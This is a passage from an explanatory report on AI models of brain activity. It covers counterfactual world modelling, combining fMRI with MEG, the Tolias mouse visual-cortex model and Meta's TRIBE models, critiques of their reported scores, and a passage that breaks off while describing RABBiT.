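Averaging repeated recordings raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels out. With four repeats in the same example, 80% of the variance in the average would come from the shared response, and a perfect model could reach 0.89. Scores on averaged and single recordings therefore aren't comparable. The Decoder reports that TRIBE v2's predictions matched a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. This is possible because each scan contains one person's noise and quirks, while the model learned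 to predict a response with most of these averaged out.

Corrected scores become unreliable when the ceiling is low. Suppose a model scores 0.2 on a noisy voxel. If the true correlation between two repeats is 0.1, the model has captured 40% of the explainable variance, but if it is 0.05, the model has captured 80%. Researchers may need many repeats to tell these cases apart, and each repeat uses scanner time that could go to new material.

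The ceiling also counts everything that differs between two viewings as noise. Some of these differences reflect real brain activity, such as the effect of a lapse in attention. A model that is given only the clip can't predict this activity, but one that also receives the participant's eye movements or answers might, and could then exceed the ceiling. Attention and memory are central to Stanford's first campaign, so its team will need to decide which differences between viewings a model should predict.

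### Counterfactual world modelling

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute names counterfactual world modelling on its project page as the machine-learning technique behind the digital brain. Yamins's group developed it for video. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) aims for a single network that can do many visual tasks without separate training for each, much as a language model can translate or summarise on request.

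A language model learns by predicting hidden words. Researchers had tried a similar method with images, cutting each picture into patches, hiding about three-quarters of them and training a network to predict the missing ones. But one patch reveals much less about a picture than one word does about a text. A grey patch could belong to almost anything, while the word "rhino" helps a reader guess a good deal about what comes next. Bear and colleagues note that these image networks need roughly a tenth of a picture to produce a plausible whole, which makes their output hard to control with only a few patches.

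They solved this by hiding patches unevenly across two frames of a video. The network sees all of the first frame but only 1% of the second (eight patches out of 800, for example), and has to predict the rest. Over a fraction of a second, most of a scene keeps its appearance and only changes position, so the network can do well by using the eight patches to work out what has moved, then moving those parts of the first frame. It learns to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the few visible patches of the second.

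In one test, Bear and colleagues used two frames of a horse and rider. The trained network predicted the effect of the camera's movement from one patch of background in the second frame. A second patch let it predict the new position of the horse and rider, and later patches let it fill in details such as the position of the legs.

The second half of the method is to alter an input and see how the prediction changes. To follow a point from one frame to the next, researchers add a small mark to it in the first frame and run the network with and without the mark:

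change = Ψ(first frame + mark, patches) − Ψ(first frame, patches)

Ψ is the trained network, and "patches" are the visible pieces of the second frame, which stay the same. If the mark is in column 10 and the change appears in column 14, the network has moved that point four columns to the right. Repeating this for every point gives a map of the scene's motion. When the mark is very faint, the calculation amounts to a derivative, so a computer can do it efficiently with the same calculus it uses in training.

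The researchers can also give the network an invented motion, in which one patch of a cup moves to the right and a patch of the table stays still. Whatever the network predicts will move with the cup patch probably belongs to the cup. The researchers can therefore find the cup's outline without ever training the network on outlines. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, a later paper by Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, also extracts several kinds of visual structure from a single network without further training on labelled data.

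Yamins also sees this as a theory of the brain. Animals learn to perceive depth, motion and objects without anyone labelling them. In *How the Vision System Might Have Arisen*, Yamins proposed that such abilities could come from learning to predict hidden parts of a scene. This theory belongs to the task-trained approach, because researchers train the network on video and only afterwards ask whether it resembles a brain.

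The original network blurred uncertain scenes because it gave one prediction for each hidden patch and learned by reducing its average error. If a ball might roll left or right, the single prediction with the lowest average error is a faint ball in both places. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes a successor method, PSI, which needs a larger model but predicts a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. PSI also feeds structures such as motion maps back into training so that the network can use them to improve its later predictions.

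### "What if" questions about a brain

The institute's page doesn't explain how a technique for video would apply to brain recordings. The simplest way would be to alter the stimulus. Researchers could remove a face from a film frame, run the encoding model on both versions and see which voxels' predicted responses change. Any encoding model allows this, and Stanford could check the predictions by showing both versions to people in the scanner.

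They could also alter the brain activity itself. Adeli (2026) described a network, Noema, that does something close to this. It was trained on 7-tesla fMRI data to predict responses to images, infer what someone was seeing and complete partly hidden patterns of brain activity. For a given image, a researcher can change the activity Noema predicts for one brain region and see how its predictions for the other regions change. The paper's author has the same name as Ehsan Adeli, a member of Stanford's consortium, but its summary doesn't mention the Digital Brain Project.

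Yamins's clinical question, where to intervene to make a diseased brain healthy, needs answers of this kind, but they are harder to trust. Suppose two regions both become active whenever a person pays attention. A network trained on recordings will learn that the two are active together, so raising the first region's activity in the model will also raise the second's. But if neither region influences the other, stimulating the first in a real brain would leave the second unchanged.

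Adeli found that responses simulated with Noema reproduced the correlations between regions across repeated viewings of each image better than ridge regression did. This supports using the model to describe which regions vary together. It can't show whether one region drives another, because the test recordings didn't involve stimulating the brain either.

Statisticians use "counterfactual" in a stricter sense than Yamins's group does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a true counterfactual is what would have happened in an actual event if one cause had been different and all the background circumstances had stayed the same. For a brain, those circumstances would include the person's alertness and mood at that moment. Scanners don't record most of these circumstances, and comparing two predictions doesn't guarantee that the circumstances are the same in both.

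*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which uses almost the same name for a different method, proves that more data alone can't solve this problem. Its example is a boat pushed by an unseen current. Suppose a model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres at full power and 6 at half power. On one trip at full power, the current carries it 13 metres. A researcher can't work out from the model alone how far the boat would have gone on that trip at half power. But if the current and the engine act as separate forces, the researcher can add the predicted difference to the distance the boat travelled, which gives 13 + (6 − 10) = 9 metres. In four simulations, this correction raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It may be too simple for a brain, since the effect of a magnetic pulse can depend on what the person is doing at the time.

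Ordinary accuracy scores may not show which models can answer such questions. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences appeared when researchers used the models to design images intended to control the firing of monkeys' neurons.

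### The runs on Marlowe

Yamins's team has tested how large a network it can train on Marlowe, a Stanford research computer. According to *Milestone*, an undated Stanford notice, the team trained a network with 80 billion parameters (weights and constants) for 24 hours on 192 H100 processors. Stored at two bytes each, the parameters take up 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of a standard H100, so the team had to divide the network among processors that constantly exchange results. The processors used 45% of their theoretical capacity for the network's own arithmetic, which is respectable for a network of this size.

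The test was far too short to train such a network properly. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so the whole run took roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of data), so the network was trained on about 15 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 1.6 trillion tokens for this network, about a hundred times as many.

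Stanford also announced a planned 30-day run for a smaller network, PSI-32B, with 32 billion parameters. On the same processors and at the same efficiency, it would train on about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 36 per parameter, which is enough for a full training run. A second version of the notice, also headed *Milestone*, says that a 30-day campaign should "produce a complete model" but doesn't mention 32 billion parameters. Neither version reports a result.

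The headlines call the 80-billion-parameter network a "brain model", but the text calls it "brain-inspired" and doesn't mention brain recordings. The team almost certainly didn't use recordings from the Digital Brain Project, because in November 2026 the project was still waiting for permission to recruit participants. The network's name, Counterfactual World Model, suggests that it learned from video, as its predecessors did. The run shows that Yamins's team can operate a very large network, but it provides no evidence about how well such a network would predict brain activity.

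### How much Stanford has said about the architecture

On its project page, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute names the technique and the kinds of data the model will learn from, and refers readers to Yamins's newsletter for more. The page doesn't give the network's size or explain what will be hidden during training or how the network will handle differences between people, and it doesn't mention PSI or Marlowe.

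Judging by the group's earlier work, the team would probably start with a network already trained on video, because its scanners can supply far fewer than a trillion tokens. Collecting 7,000 hours of fMRI at one image every two seconds would produce 12.6 million images. Even at a thousand tokens per image, that is about 13 billion tokens, roughly 1% of what PSI-32B would process in 30 days.

From there the team could take the conventional approach and add a final layer for each person and scanner, as in the equation for **y**ᵢ. Or it could train the network on both video and brain recordings, hiding parts of each and having the network fill in either from the other. This would be a natural extension of PSI, which already mixes video with other kinds of data, such as motion maps. Researchers could then also alter the activity in one region and see what the network predicts elsewhere, which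 they can't do with a model that has only a final layer for each person. Chan reported that the project hopes to predict the effects of disrupting brain activity, and the second design suits that goal better.

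## Can two imprecise recordings give a more precise model?

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's super-resolution hypothesis is that a model that has to match both kinds of scan, as well as "rich behavioral outputs", will have a higher resolution than the scans, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". Invasive recordings come from electrodes that surgeons place on or inside the brain, usually to locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures.

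At its most modest, the proposal is to combine fMRI's spatial detail with MEG's detail in time, so that the model would follow each cubic millimetre of cortex from one millisecond to the next, which neither scanner can do alone. A more ambitious reading is that the model would also show detail too small for fMRI or too brief for MEG. The institute's phrase "even higher resolution" suggests this second reading, but its page gives no figure in millimetres or milliseconds.

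"Invasive" is also a loose standard, because an electrode on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of many neurons, while a fine needle in the cortex can pick up a single one. The Transmitter's *To understand the brain as a network organ* describes a neglected middle scale between single cells and the 100 to 200 areas that researchers usually distinguish with fMRI. A model could show much of the activity at that middle scale, and be about as precise as surface electrodes, without revealing anything about individual neurons.

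### One hidden pattern, two predictions

Yamins told Weiler that MRI and MEG together could "triangulate" the brain's responses. To do this, a model can include a hidden layer that represents the activity of every patch of cortex at every moment. Nobody measures this activity. The model uses it to calculate what each scanner should have recorded:

predicted MEG = field map × hidden activity at that moment

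predicted fMRI = each patch's hidden activity, smeared over the following seconds by a blood-flow filter

The training program compares both predictions with the real recordings and adjusts the network until both fit. Putting activity in the wrong place should make the fMRI prediction less accurate, while errors in timing should do the same to the MEG prediction.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the cortex has only two patches, A and B, and a clip lasts for two moments. fMRI is too slow to separate the moments, so it gives each patch's total activity over both, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. A single MEG sensor can't separate the patches, so it gives their total activity at each moment, which is 2 both times.

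| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | fMRI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Patch B | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| MEG total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The activity could be A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 1), or A = (1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Both fit all four readings exactly, and so does any average of the two. The four readings can't determine the four unknowns because the fMRI totals and the MEG totals must both add up to 4, so any three readings determine the fourth.

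A second MEG sensor, closer to A, that counts A's activity twice and B's once would distinguish the two possibilities. It would read 4 and then 3 if A = (2, 1), but 3 and then 4 if A = (1, 2). With as many sensors as patches, though, we could have found the answer from MEG alone, without fMRI.

Real brain recordings use far fewer sensors than there are patches of cortex to estimate. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (Jin and Wehbe, 2025) divides the cortex into 8,196 patches and estimates the activity of each one 50 times a second, which makes 819,600 unknown values over two seconds. In that time, 306 MEG sensors supply 30,600 readings and one fMRI image supplies another 8,196, so there are about 21 unknowns for every reading. Stanford's helmet has 144 sensors, which would make the ratio higher, and smaller patches would raise it further.

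### What can replace the missing sensors

Researchers have used fMRI to help interpret MEG since at least the 1990s. One established method, fMRI-weighted minimum-norm estimation, finds the smallest currents that fit the MEG readings but allows larger currents in patches with a strong fMRI response. In the toy case, giving A three times B's weight splits every MEG reading three to one, so A = (1.5, 1.5) and B = (0.5, 0.5). This fits all four readings too. But a fixed split can't show that one patch was active before the other, and the calculation doesn't use what the participant was hearing.

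An encoding model does use that information. Suppose the clip is a word followed by a tone, and that each patch always responds to the word in the same way. The researchers then play a second clip, which is just the word played twice. A's fMRI total for this clip will be 4 if its response to the word is 2, and 2 if its response is 1, so the researchers can tell which response is right without a second sensor.

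Films and stories do this on a large scale, because words, faces and sounds recur in new combinations. Each recurrence adds readings without adding unknowns, as long as the response stays constant. In Jin and Wehbe's network, the activity of all 8,196 patches at a given moment depends on just 256 numbers, which the network calculates from the story. If each patch's activity could vary independently at every moment, an hour of listening would involve about 1.5 billion unknown values. The table that converts the 256 numbers into activity has about 2.1 million weights, which stay the same for every moment of every story. Sharing the network between people reduces the unknowns further, but assumes that their brains follow similar rules.

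Behaviour could rule out more possibilities if, as Yamins argues, there are only a few good ways to do a hard task. It also constrains timing. If participants can reliably name a speaker 600 milliseconds after a voice starts, some part of the brain must have distinguished that voice from others before then. But different internal processes can lead to the same answer, and one button press can't show which of two neighbouring patches produced it. Behaviour is probably more useful for working out what the brain has computed, and by when, than for adding fine spatial detail.

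### How a perfect fit can be wrong

The assumption that resolved the toy case can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose A responds to the word only the first time, and B responds when the word is repeated. The true activity in the second clip is then A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2). Each patch has an fMRI total of 2, and the single MEG sensor reads 2 at both moments.

A model that doesn't account for repetition can still match every reading from both clips by giving each patch a response of 1 to the word, then giving A a response of 2 to the tone and B no response to it. But this model shows B responding to the first word, when B was silent. Playing the same two clips a hundred more times would not reveal the error.

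A different clip would expose the error. If silence followed the word, the model would predict an fMRI total of 1 for each patch, but the scanner would record 2 for A and 0 for B. This is a good reason to test the model on held-out conditions, as Stanford plans, and to design varied tasks instead of just recording more hours of film. It also matters for the first campaign, because memory is one of the abilities being studied and repetition is likely to change how the brain responds. But no choice of clips can expose an error that leaves both scans unchanged in every condition.

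*A Pre-trained EEG-to-MEG Generative Framework for Enhancing BCI Decoding* (2026) describes a network that generates artificial MEG from EEG. Adding the artificial MEG to the EEG gave sharper images of brain activity than EEG alone, and the images closely resembled those made with real MEG. But the artificial MEG contains no new measurement of the participant. Its extra detail comes from patterns learned from other recordings, so it will tend to be right for typical brains and may be wrong for unusual ones, including those of patients. The researchers also judged the images against those from real MEG, which are themselves uncertain.

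### A trial with radio stories

*A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) identifies only a few large models of MEG so far, with modest training data and limited benchmarks, and lists combining MEG with fMRI and behaviour as a future direction. Jin and Wehbe's study is therefore a useful small test of the idea behind Stanford's hypothesis, although it used older scanners and data unrelated to the project's.

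They recorded MEG from five people listening to more than seven hours of stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*. For fMRI, they used an existing dataset from eight other people, who had heard the same stories in a 3-tesla scanner. The network received three descriptions of each story 50 times a second: the meaning of the current word in context, taken from the language model GPT-2; the speech sound; and the mix of pitches. It used the preceding ten seconds of these descriptions to calculate the hidden activity on a standard "average" brain.

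A fixed calculation then moved this activity onto each person's cortex. For the MEG listeners, the network multiplied the activity by a field map based on the shape of the person's head. For the fMRI listeners, it took the strength of each patch's current, ignoring the direction, and applied a blood-flow filter whose shape it could adjust. Jin and Wehbe trained the network on MEG alone for the first 20 passes through the data so that it would learn the timing, then on both kinds of recording with equal weight.

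They tested it on four stories that they had kept out of training, and compared it with linear models that they had fitted separately to each person and scanner. The scores are average correlations with the recordings, for MEG sensors over the temporal lobes and for the best-predicted quarter of the patches in fMRI:

| | Combined network | Separate linear models |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, five listeners | 0.054 to 0.109 | 0.033 to 0.074 |
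| fMRI, eight listeners | 0.130 to 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.268 |

The combined network did better for all five MEG listeners and slightly worse for all eight fMRI listeners. The MEG scores are very low partly because the recordings are so noisy. Jin and Wehbe estimated that the signal was on average about a tenth as large as the noise, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.1 with one recording from a typical sensor, or 0.14 with the average of two. They suggest that the fMRI scores fell because the network uses one pattern of hidden activity for everyone and can't allow for differences in layout between people. This would be a bigger problem at the millimetre scale, where two people's brains match less well.

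Predicting scans doesn't show that the estimated brain activity is correct, so Jin and Wehbe also ran simulations in which they knew the true activity. They invented activity that followed the stories, calculated the MEG and fMRI signals it would produce, added noise and tried to recover the original activity. Their network recovered it more accurately than fMRI-weighted minimum-norm estimation at every noise level, in both space and time. However, the simulations favoured their network because the invented activity depended on the same story descriptions that the network receives, and the older method doesn't use the story.

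### The check against electrodes

The study's strongest evidence comes from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. None of the patients had contributed to the training data. Jin and Wehbe ran the podcast through their network and took the hidden activity of the patch nearest each of the 1,268 electrodes as the prediction for that electrode. For 916 electrodes, or 72%, the prediction had a statistically significant correlation with the recording.

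They then tried to match each prediction to the right minute of the recording rather than another minute from the same electrode. This worked better than chance for 683 electrodes, or 54%. That is impressive without any training on electrodes, and it suggests that the hidden activity is at least partly real. But because both minutes came from the same electrode, the test shows that the network had the timing roughly right and provides little evidence about location, since the prediction for a patch three centimetres away might also have passed.

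In another test, Jin and Wehbe fitted a linear model that predicted each electrode from the combined network's hidden activity. It did better than a linear model that worked directly from descriptions of the podcast, however much electrode data they used for fitting. This is the closest the study comes to "rivaling" invasive recordings. However, there were at most 20 minutes of electrode data to learn from, while the combined network had already learned from hours of stories. Its advantage may come more from this earlier training than from finer detail about the brain. Jin and Wehbe did not report how the same network would have done after training on only MEG or only fMRI, a comparison that would show whether combining the scans helped.

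The grid is also too coarse to test super-resolution. If 8,196 patches cover a cortex of about 2,000 square centimetres, they are about 5 millimetres apart, and the network estimates activity 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. Its hidden activity is therefore coarser in space than ordinary fMRI and coarser in time than MEG. The results support the modest reading of Stanford's hypothesis, that a model can combine the strengths of both scans, but they don't test the ambitious reading, that a model can be finer in space than fMRI or finer in time than MEG. The network also covers only the cortex, and since the participants just listened, there was no behaviour for it to match.

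Stanford's data should be better. The same people will have both kinds of scan, so the team won't have to match one group's MEG to another group's fMRI. The team will also have far more recordings, a stronger magnet and sensors closer to the head.

### Do both scanners detect the same activity?

The approach assumes that the two recordings come from the same hidden activity, or at least from reliably related activities, which may not be true. Winawer, Kay and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Asynchronous Broadband Signals Are the Principal Source of the BOLD Response* that the fMRI signal in the human visual cortex mainly reflects neural activity that is not synchronised.

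The strength of the MEG signal depends heavily on synchrony. If 10,000 equal currents rise and fall together, their combined field is 10,000 times that of one current. If they fluctuate independently, they mostly cancel, and the combined field is typically about √10,000 = 100 times that of one current. The neurons could use much the same energy in both cases. A patch can therefore have a strong fMRI response and a weak MEG signal, and a change in synchrony can alter the MEG signal without changing the fMRI signal.

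A model that derives both scans from one current per patch would have to distort that current to fit them. Stanford could instead give each patch two hidden quantities, one for overall activity and one for synchrony. This would be more realistic, but it would double the number of unknowns, and each scan would provide less information about the other.

### A test that could decide the matter

The institute's validation plan does not mention electrodes, though the datasets from other groups could include electrode recordings. Validation would need such recordings, because two different hidden patterns can predict the same scans, and scans alone cannot show which pattern is right.

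For a fair test, the team would fix the model's predictions before looking at any electrode data. It would train the same network three times, on fMRI alone, on MEG alone and on both, using the same number of hours of recordings each time. If the version trained on both predicted the electrode data no better than the best single-scanner version, the case for combining the two kinds of recording would be weak, even if that version predicted new scans well. Ideally, some of the patients would also have both scans before surgery, so that differences between people couldn't explain a failure.

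The score also has to reward fine detail. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity, so a blurred model can do well on each of them. Suppose 90% of the variance at two neighbouring sites comes from activity they share, and the other 10% is particular to each site. A model that captures only the shared part would reach a correlation of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with both recordings, but it would predict no difference between them, so it would score zero on a test of that difference. For the ambitious form of the hypothesis to hold, the model must predict how activity at two sites within the same voxel will differ, without any fitting to electrodes. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the model reliably failed to do this where the electrodes showed a clear and repeatable difference.

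Surgeons place electrodes where a patient needs them, which leaves most of the brain unchecked. Animal studies can cover an area more densely. Issa, Papanastassiou and DiCarlo (2013) used a stereo X-ray system to locate thousands of recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. They mapped the neurons' preferences in finer detail than a voxel and could compare the map with fMRI. If researchers trained a fused model on scans of a monkey's brain, a map like this could show whether the model's extra detail was real across a whole region, although the result might not carry over to people.

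## How well do existing models predict brain activity?

Researchers can check a model of a mouse's brain neuron by neuron because they can open the skull and observe the neurons directly. The best model of this kind predicts the activity of individual neurons in the mouse visual cortex well, even for types of image it wasn't trained on. Models of the human brain have to be trained on fMRI data, and they score lower. Both kinds have been trained mainly on data from animals or people who were only watching or listening, whereas Stanford's participants will also perform tasks.

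### The mouse visual cortex

Tolias's group built the mouse model. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. The mice were genetically altered so that their neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when a neuron fires. A laser microscope measured the glow of thousands of neurons six or seven times a second through a 4-millimetre opening in the skull. The mice could run on a treadmill but couldn't move their heads. According to Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, the team showed them clips from action films such as *Mad Max* because mice see movement much better than detail.

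Wang and colleagues trained the shared part of their network on data from eight of the mice, with about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of recording. The neurons came from six areas of the visual cortex, so the model covers only vision.

The network has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position. The second estimates how alert the mouse was from its running and pupil size. The third and largest, the core, turns the outputs of the first two into features. The last assigns each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights, which it uses to predict the neuron's activity from the core's features at that location. Removing either of the first two parts reduced accuracy by less than 3%, so the behavioural data added little for mice that were only watching the screen.

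Wang and colleagues attribute most of the model's accuracy to the size of the dataset, but the network's design also matters. When they trained the network on recordings from an earlier study, it was 25 to 46% more accurate than the previous best model on the same data.

### New mice and new images

Wang and colleagues tested whether the core had learned something general by freezing it and fitting only the other three parts to four new mice. They compared these models with ones trained from scratch on each mouse. The scores below are correlations divided by the noise ceiling, so a perfect model would score 1.

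| Test | Score to reach | Recording needed with the shared core | Recording needed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New film clips | 0.65 | under 30 minutes | over 60 minutes |
| Drifting striped patches | 0.55 | 16 minutes | over 60 minutes |

A score of 0.65 means that the model explains 0.65² = 42% of the explainable variance. The result for striped patches is more surprising than the one for film clips, because the team trained every part of the model only on natural films. The shared core also improved predictions for still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting noise. Earlier models trained on films had predicted responses to artificial images poorly.

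Wang and colleagues also compared the model's preferred angles with those of living mice. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, which researchers usually find by showing an animal a long series of patterns. The team did this for about 30,000 neurons in three mice, then ran the same patterns through models of those mice, which they had fitted using only films. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective in the model, the preferred angles in the model and the animal differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cut-off that included 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees, compared with 45 for guessing. These are very good results, but they exclude the majority of neurons, which had weaker preferences.

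### Predicting cell types and wiring

The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of another mouse's visual cortex, then sliced up the tissue and mapped the cells and their connections with an electron microscope. Recording sessions provided only about 42 minutes of training data on average. Models trained from scratch on single sessions scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while those using the shared core scored between 0.58 and 0.76.

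Wang and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's 512 weights, which describe what it responds to, can also predict its cell type. A simple classifier chose the right type out of 11 in 32% of cases, averaged across the types, compared with 9% for guessing. But the classifier might have been detecting depth, because different cell types lie at different depths and the microscope's images get noisier further down. The team therefore compared a classifier that received only the depth with one that received both the depth and the weights. The second did significantly better, so the weights contain some information about cell type.

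In companion studies, the same weights helped predict which neurons connect, beyond what the closeness of their branches could explain. Researchers already knew that similar neurons tend to connect, and the model helped them work out which similarities matter most. Bai reports that neurons tend to connect with others that respond to the same kind of stimulus, rather than with those that respond to the same part of the visual field.

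Tolias's team has since been working on larger networks. An undated Stanford notice, *The Enigma Project*, describes networks with about a billion parameters that learn from simultaneous recordings of neurons, visual stimuli and animals' behaviour. As the models and datasets grew, the team increased its use of Marlowe from 8 processors to 64. The notice gives no accuracy scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the larger networks predict neurons' activity better than the 2025 model.

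### TRIBE and the Algonauts contest

Some of the best-documented models of the human brain come from Meta. Its first, TRIBE, won Algonauts 2025, a contest in which 263 teams predicted four people's fMRI responses to films. The teams could train their models on dozens of hours of 3-tesla scans from each person, recorded mostly while that person watched the sitcom *Friends*.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, passed each film through three existing AI networks: Llama 3.2 for the transcript, Wav2Vec-BERT for the sound and V-JEPA 2 for the pictures. They kept these networks fixed and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to combine their features over time. A separate final layer for each person then predicted the average activity of 1,000 patches of cortex. During training, the team randomly switched off some of the inputs so that the model could also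 cope with a silent film or a podcast. Its contest entry combined the predictions of 1,000 versions of the network.

The first phase of the contest tested the models on a new season of *Friends*, and the second on films unlike anything in the training data. TRIBE's average correlations with the scans were:

| Test material | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.32 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 |
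| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.24 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.23 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.19 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.19 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 |

TRIBE won with an average of 0.2146 on the unfamiliar films. The runner-up scored 0.2096 and the fifth-placed team 0.2055, so several teams got almost the same result with different models.

These correlations look low partly because the scans are noisy. The four people had watched two of the training films twice, so d'Ascoli and colleagues could estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could reach given the noise. TRIBE reached 54% of this ceiling on average, and came close to it in areas that process sound and language. The paper describes the average as capturing 54% of the explainable variance, but explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 30%.

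Even that result is for material much like the training data, where TRIBE's correlation was about 0.31. This was 0.54 of the ceiling, so the ceiling was about 0.57. On the unfamiliar films, TRIBE's correlation was 0.21. If the ceiling was similar for those films, TRIBE reached 0.21 ÷ 0.57 = 0.37 of it and accounted for about 14% of the explainable variance.

The team also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Using only the transcript, the sound or the pictures gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.25, compared with 0.31 for all three together. Removing the transformer lowered the correlation to 0.23, about as much as removing two of the three inputs, but training a separate model for each person lowered it only to 0.29. When researchers have dozens of hours of data from each participant, as Stanford should, pooling people seems to help only a little with predicting those same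 people, though it matters much more for predicting someone new.

### TRIBE v2 and people it has not seen

Meta released TRIBE v2, a successor to TRIBE, in March 2026. It uses the same three kinds of input and a similar transformer, but predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and in 8,802 voxels deeper in the brain, according to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. That is about 29 times as many outputs as TRIBE. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) claims a 70-fold increase in resolution over "similar models" but doesn't name them.

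Meta's team trained the main TRIBE v2 model on 452 hours of brain scans from 25 people. About 60% of those hours came from four people, the same four as in the Algonauts contest. The team kept another 666 hours, from 695 other people, for testing. TRIBE v2 is usually said to have learned from more than 1,000 hours of scans of 720 people, which is misleading because that total of 1,118 hours includes the test data. The training data is therefore less diverse than the usual description suggests, but the test is more convincing because it involved hundreds of people whose scans were not in the training data.

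TRIBE v2 has a separate final layer for each participant, plus one extra layer for predicting the responses of people it wasn't trained on. In a randomly chosen tenth of the training steps, the network made its prediction through this extra layer, which therefore learned a response that suits people in general. For someone new, TRIBE v2 uses this layer to predict the response of a typical person.

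The team compared these predictions with the average response of each group of test participants. The best result came from 176 people in the Human Connectome Project, who had watched film clips in a 7-tesla scanner. For this group, the correlation was close to 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and the group average. The reported figure is therefore correct, but it measures agreement with an average of many people and is weak evidence of how well TRIBE v2 predicts any one person's response.

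It also isn't a score against the noise ceiling, though the paper's numbers allow a rough estimate of one. Suppose every scan contains the same shared response plus its own independent noise. If a typical scan correlates at 0.2 with the average of the others, the shared response makes up about 4.5% of that scan's variance. In the average of 176 scans, most of the noise cancels out and the shared response makes up about 89%. A perfect model would then reach a correlation of √0.89 ≈ 0.94. TRIBE v2's correlation of 0.4 means it explains 16% of the variance, which is 18% of what a perfect model could explain. By this estimate, the model misses most of the response that people have in common, even though it can predict the average better than most individual scans do.

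TRIBE v2 can adapt to a particular person with some additional scanning. Meta's team trained it further on half of each test participant's recordings (at most an hour) and tested it on the rest. It predicted each participant's brain activity two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch on the same recordings.

### Repeating classic experiments on the model

If a model predicts brain activity well enough, researchers can test experiments on it before scanning people. Meta's team tried this with experiments from the Individual Brain Charting project, which has scanned volunteers doing many standard tasks. They gave TRIBE v2 the original pictures, one every eight seconds, and looked for brain areas where it predicted a stronger response to one category than to the others. The model predicted stronger responses to faces, places, bodies and written words in the areas where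 decades of experiments had found them, and its maps resembled those from the volunteers.

It also reproduced several findings about language. Speech activated the known language areas more than other sounds did, and whole sentences produced a more left-sided response than lists of words did. Two areas that researchers associate with processing emotion responded more to descriptions of emotional pain than to descriptions of physical pain.

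This is impressive because the model had learned mostly from films and stories, which are very unlike a face flashed on a screen for one second. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The predicted response peaked five seconds after each picture, as it should, but the team had already shifted all the scans by five seconds to allow for the slow blood response. For one comparison of speech with other sounds, the original film wasn't available, so the team used clips from the Algonauts recordings, which had also supplied training data. And researchers already knew the answer in every case, so the model may still be wrong about experiments that nobody has done.

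The choice of experiments also left gaps. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's team did not test three of the best-established features of the sensory cortex: its map of positions in the visual field, its map of sound pitch, and an area that specialises in motion. TRIBE v2 is probably weak on the first, because the team saved memory by averaging the picture features over the whole frame, which discards the information about where things are. When a face moves from the left of the screen to the right, the early visual cortex responds in a different place, but TRIBE v2 receives nearly the same input. Meta's team acknowledges that the averaging probably makes the model's predictions worse in early visual areas.

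Others have tried to use the predictions outside neuroscience. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) combined TRIBE's predictions for the whole cortex into a single measure of the predicted brain response to each second of a video. This measure did not predict which parts of a video viewers replay. TRIBE's brain predictions could still be accurate, since total activity in a real brain might not predict replays either. But the result is a reason to be cautious about selling such a model as a measure of engagement.

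### A smaller model for speech

In November 2026, The Transmitter reported that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others had released or started building foundation models of human or mouse brains that year. One of the new human models, Adeli's Noema, predicts responses to still images. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) built another, taking almost the opposite approach to Meta's. Their network predicts responses only to speech, and they trained it on about 234 hours of scans from six people watching *Friends*.

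RABBiT starts from an existing speech network with 90 million parameters. Unlike Meta's team, Moussa and Toneva adjusted this network using the brain recordings, through small add-on layers that leave most of it unchanged. The model then learns, for each of 30 brain regions, which moments of the recent speech to use. The final step splits the prediction into two parts:

response = shared patterns + personal patterns

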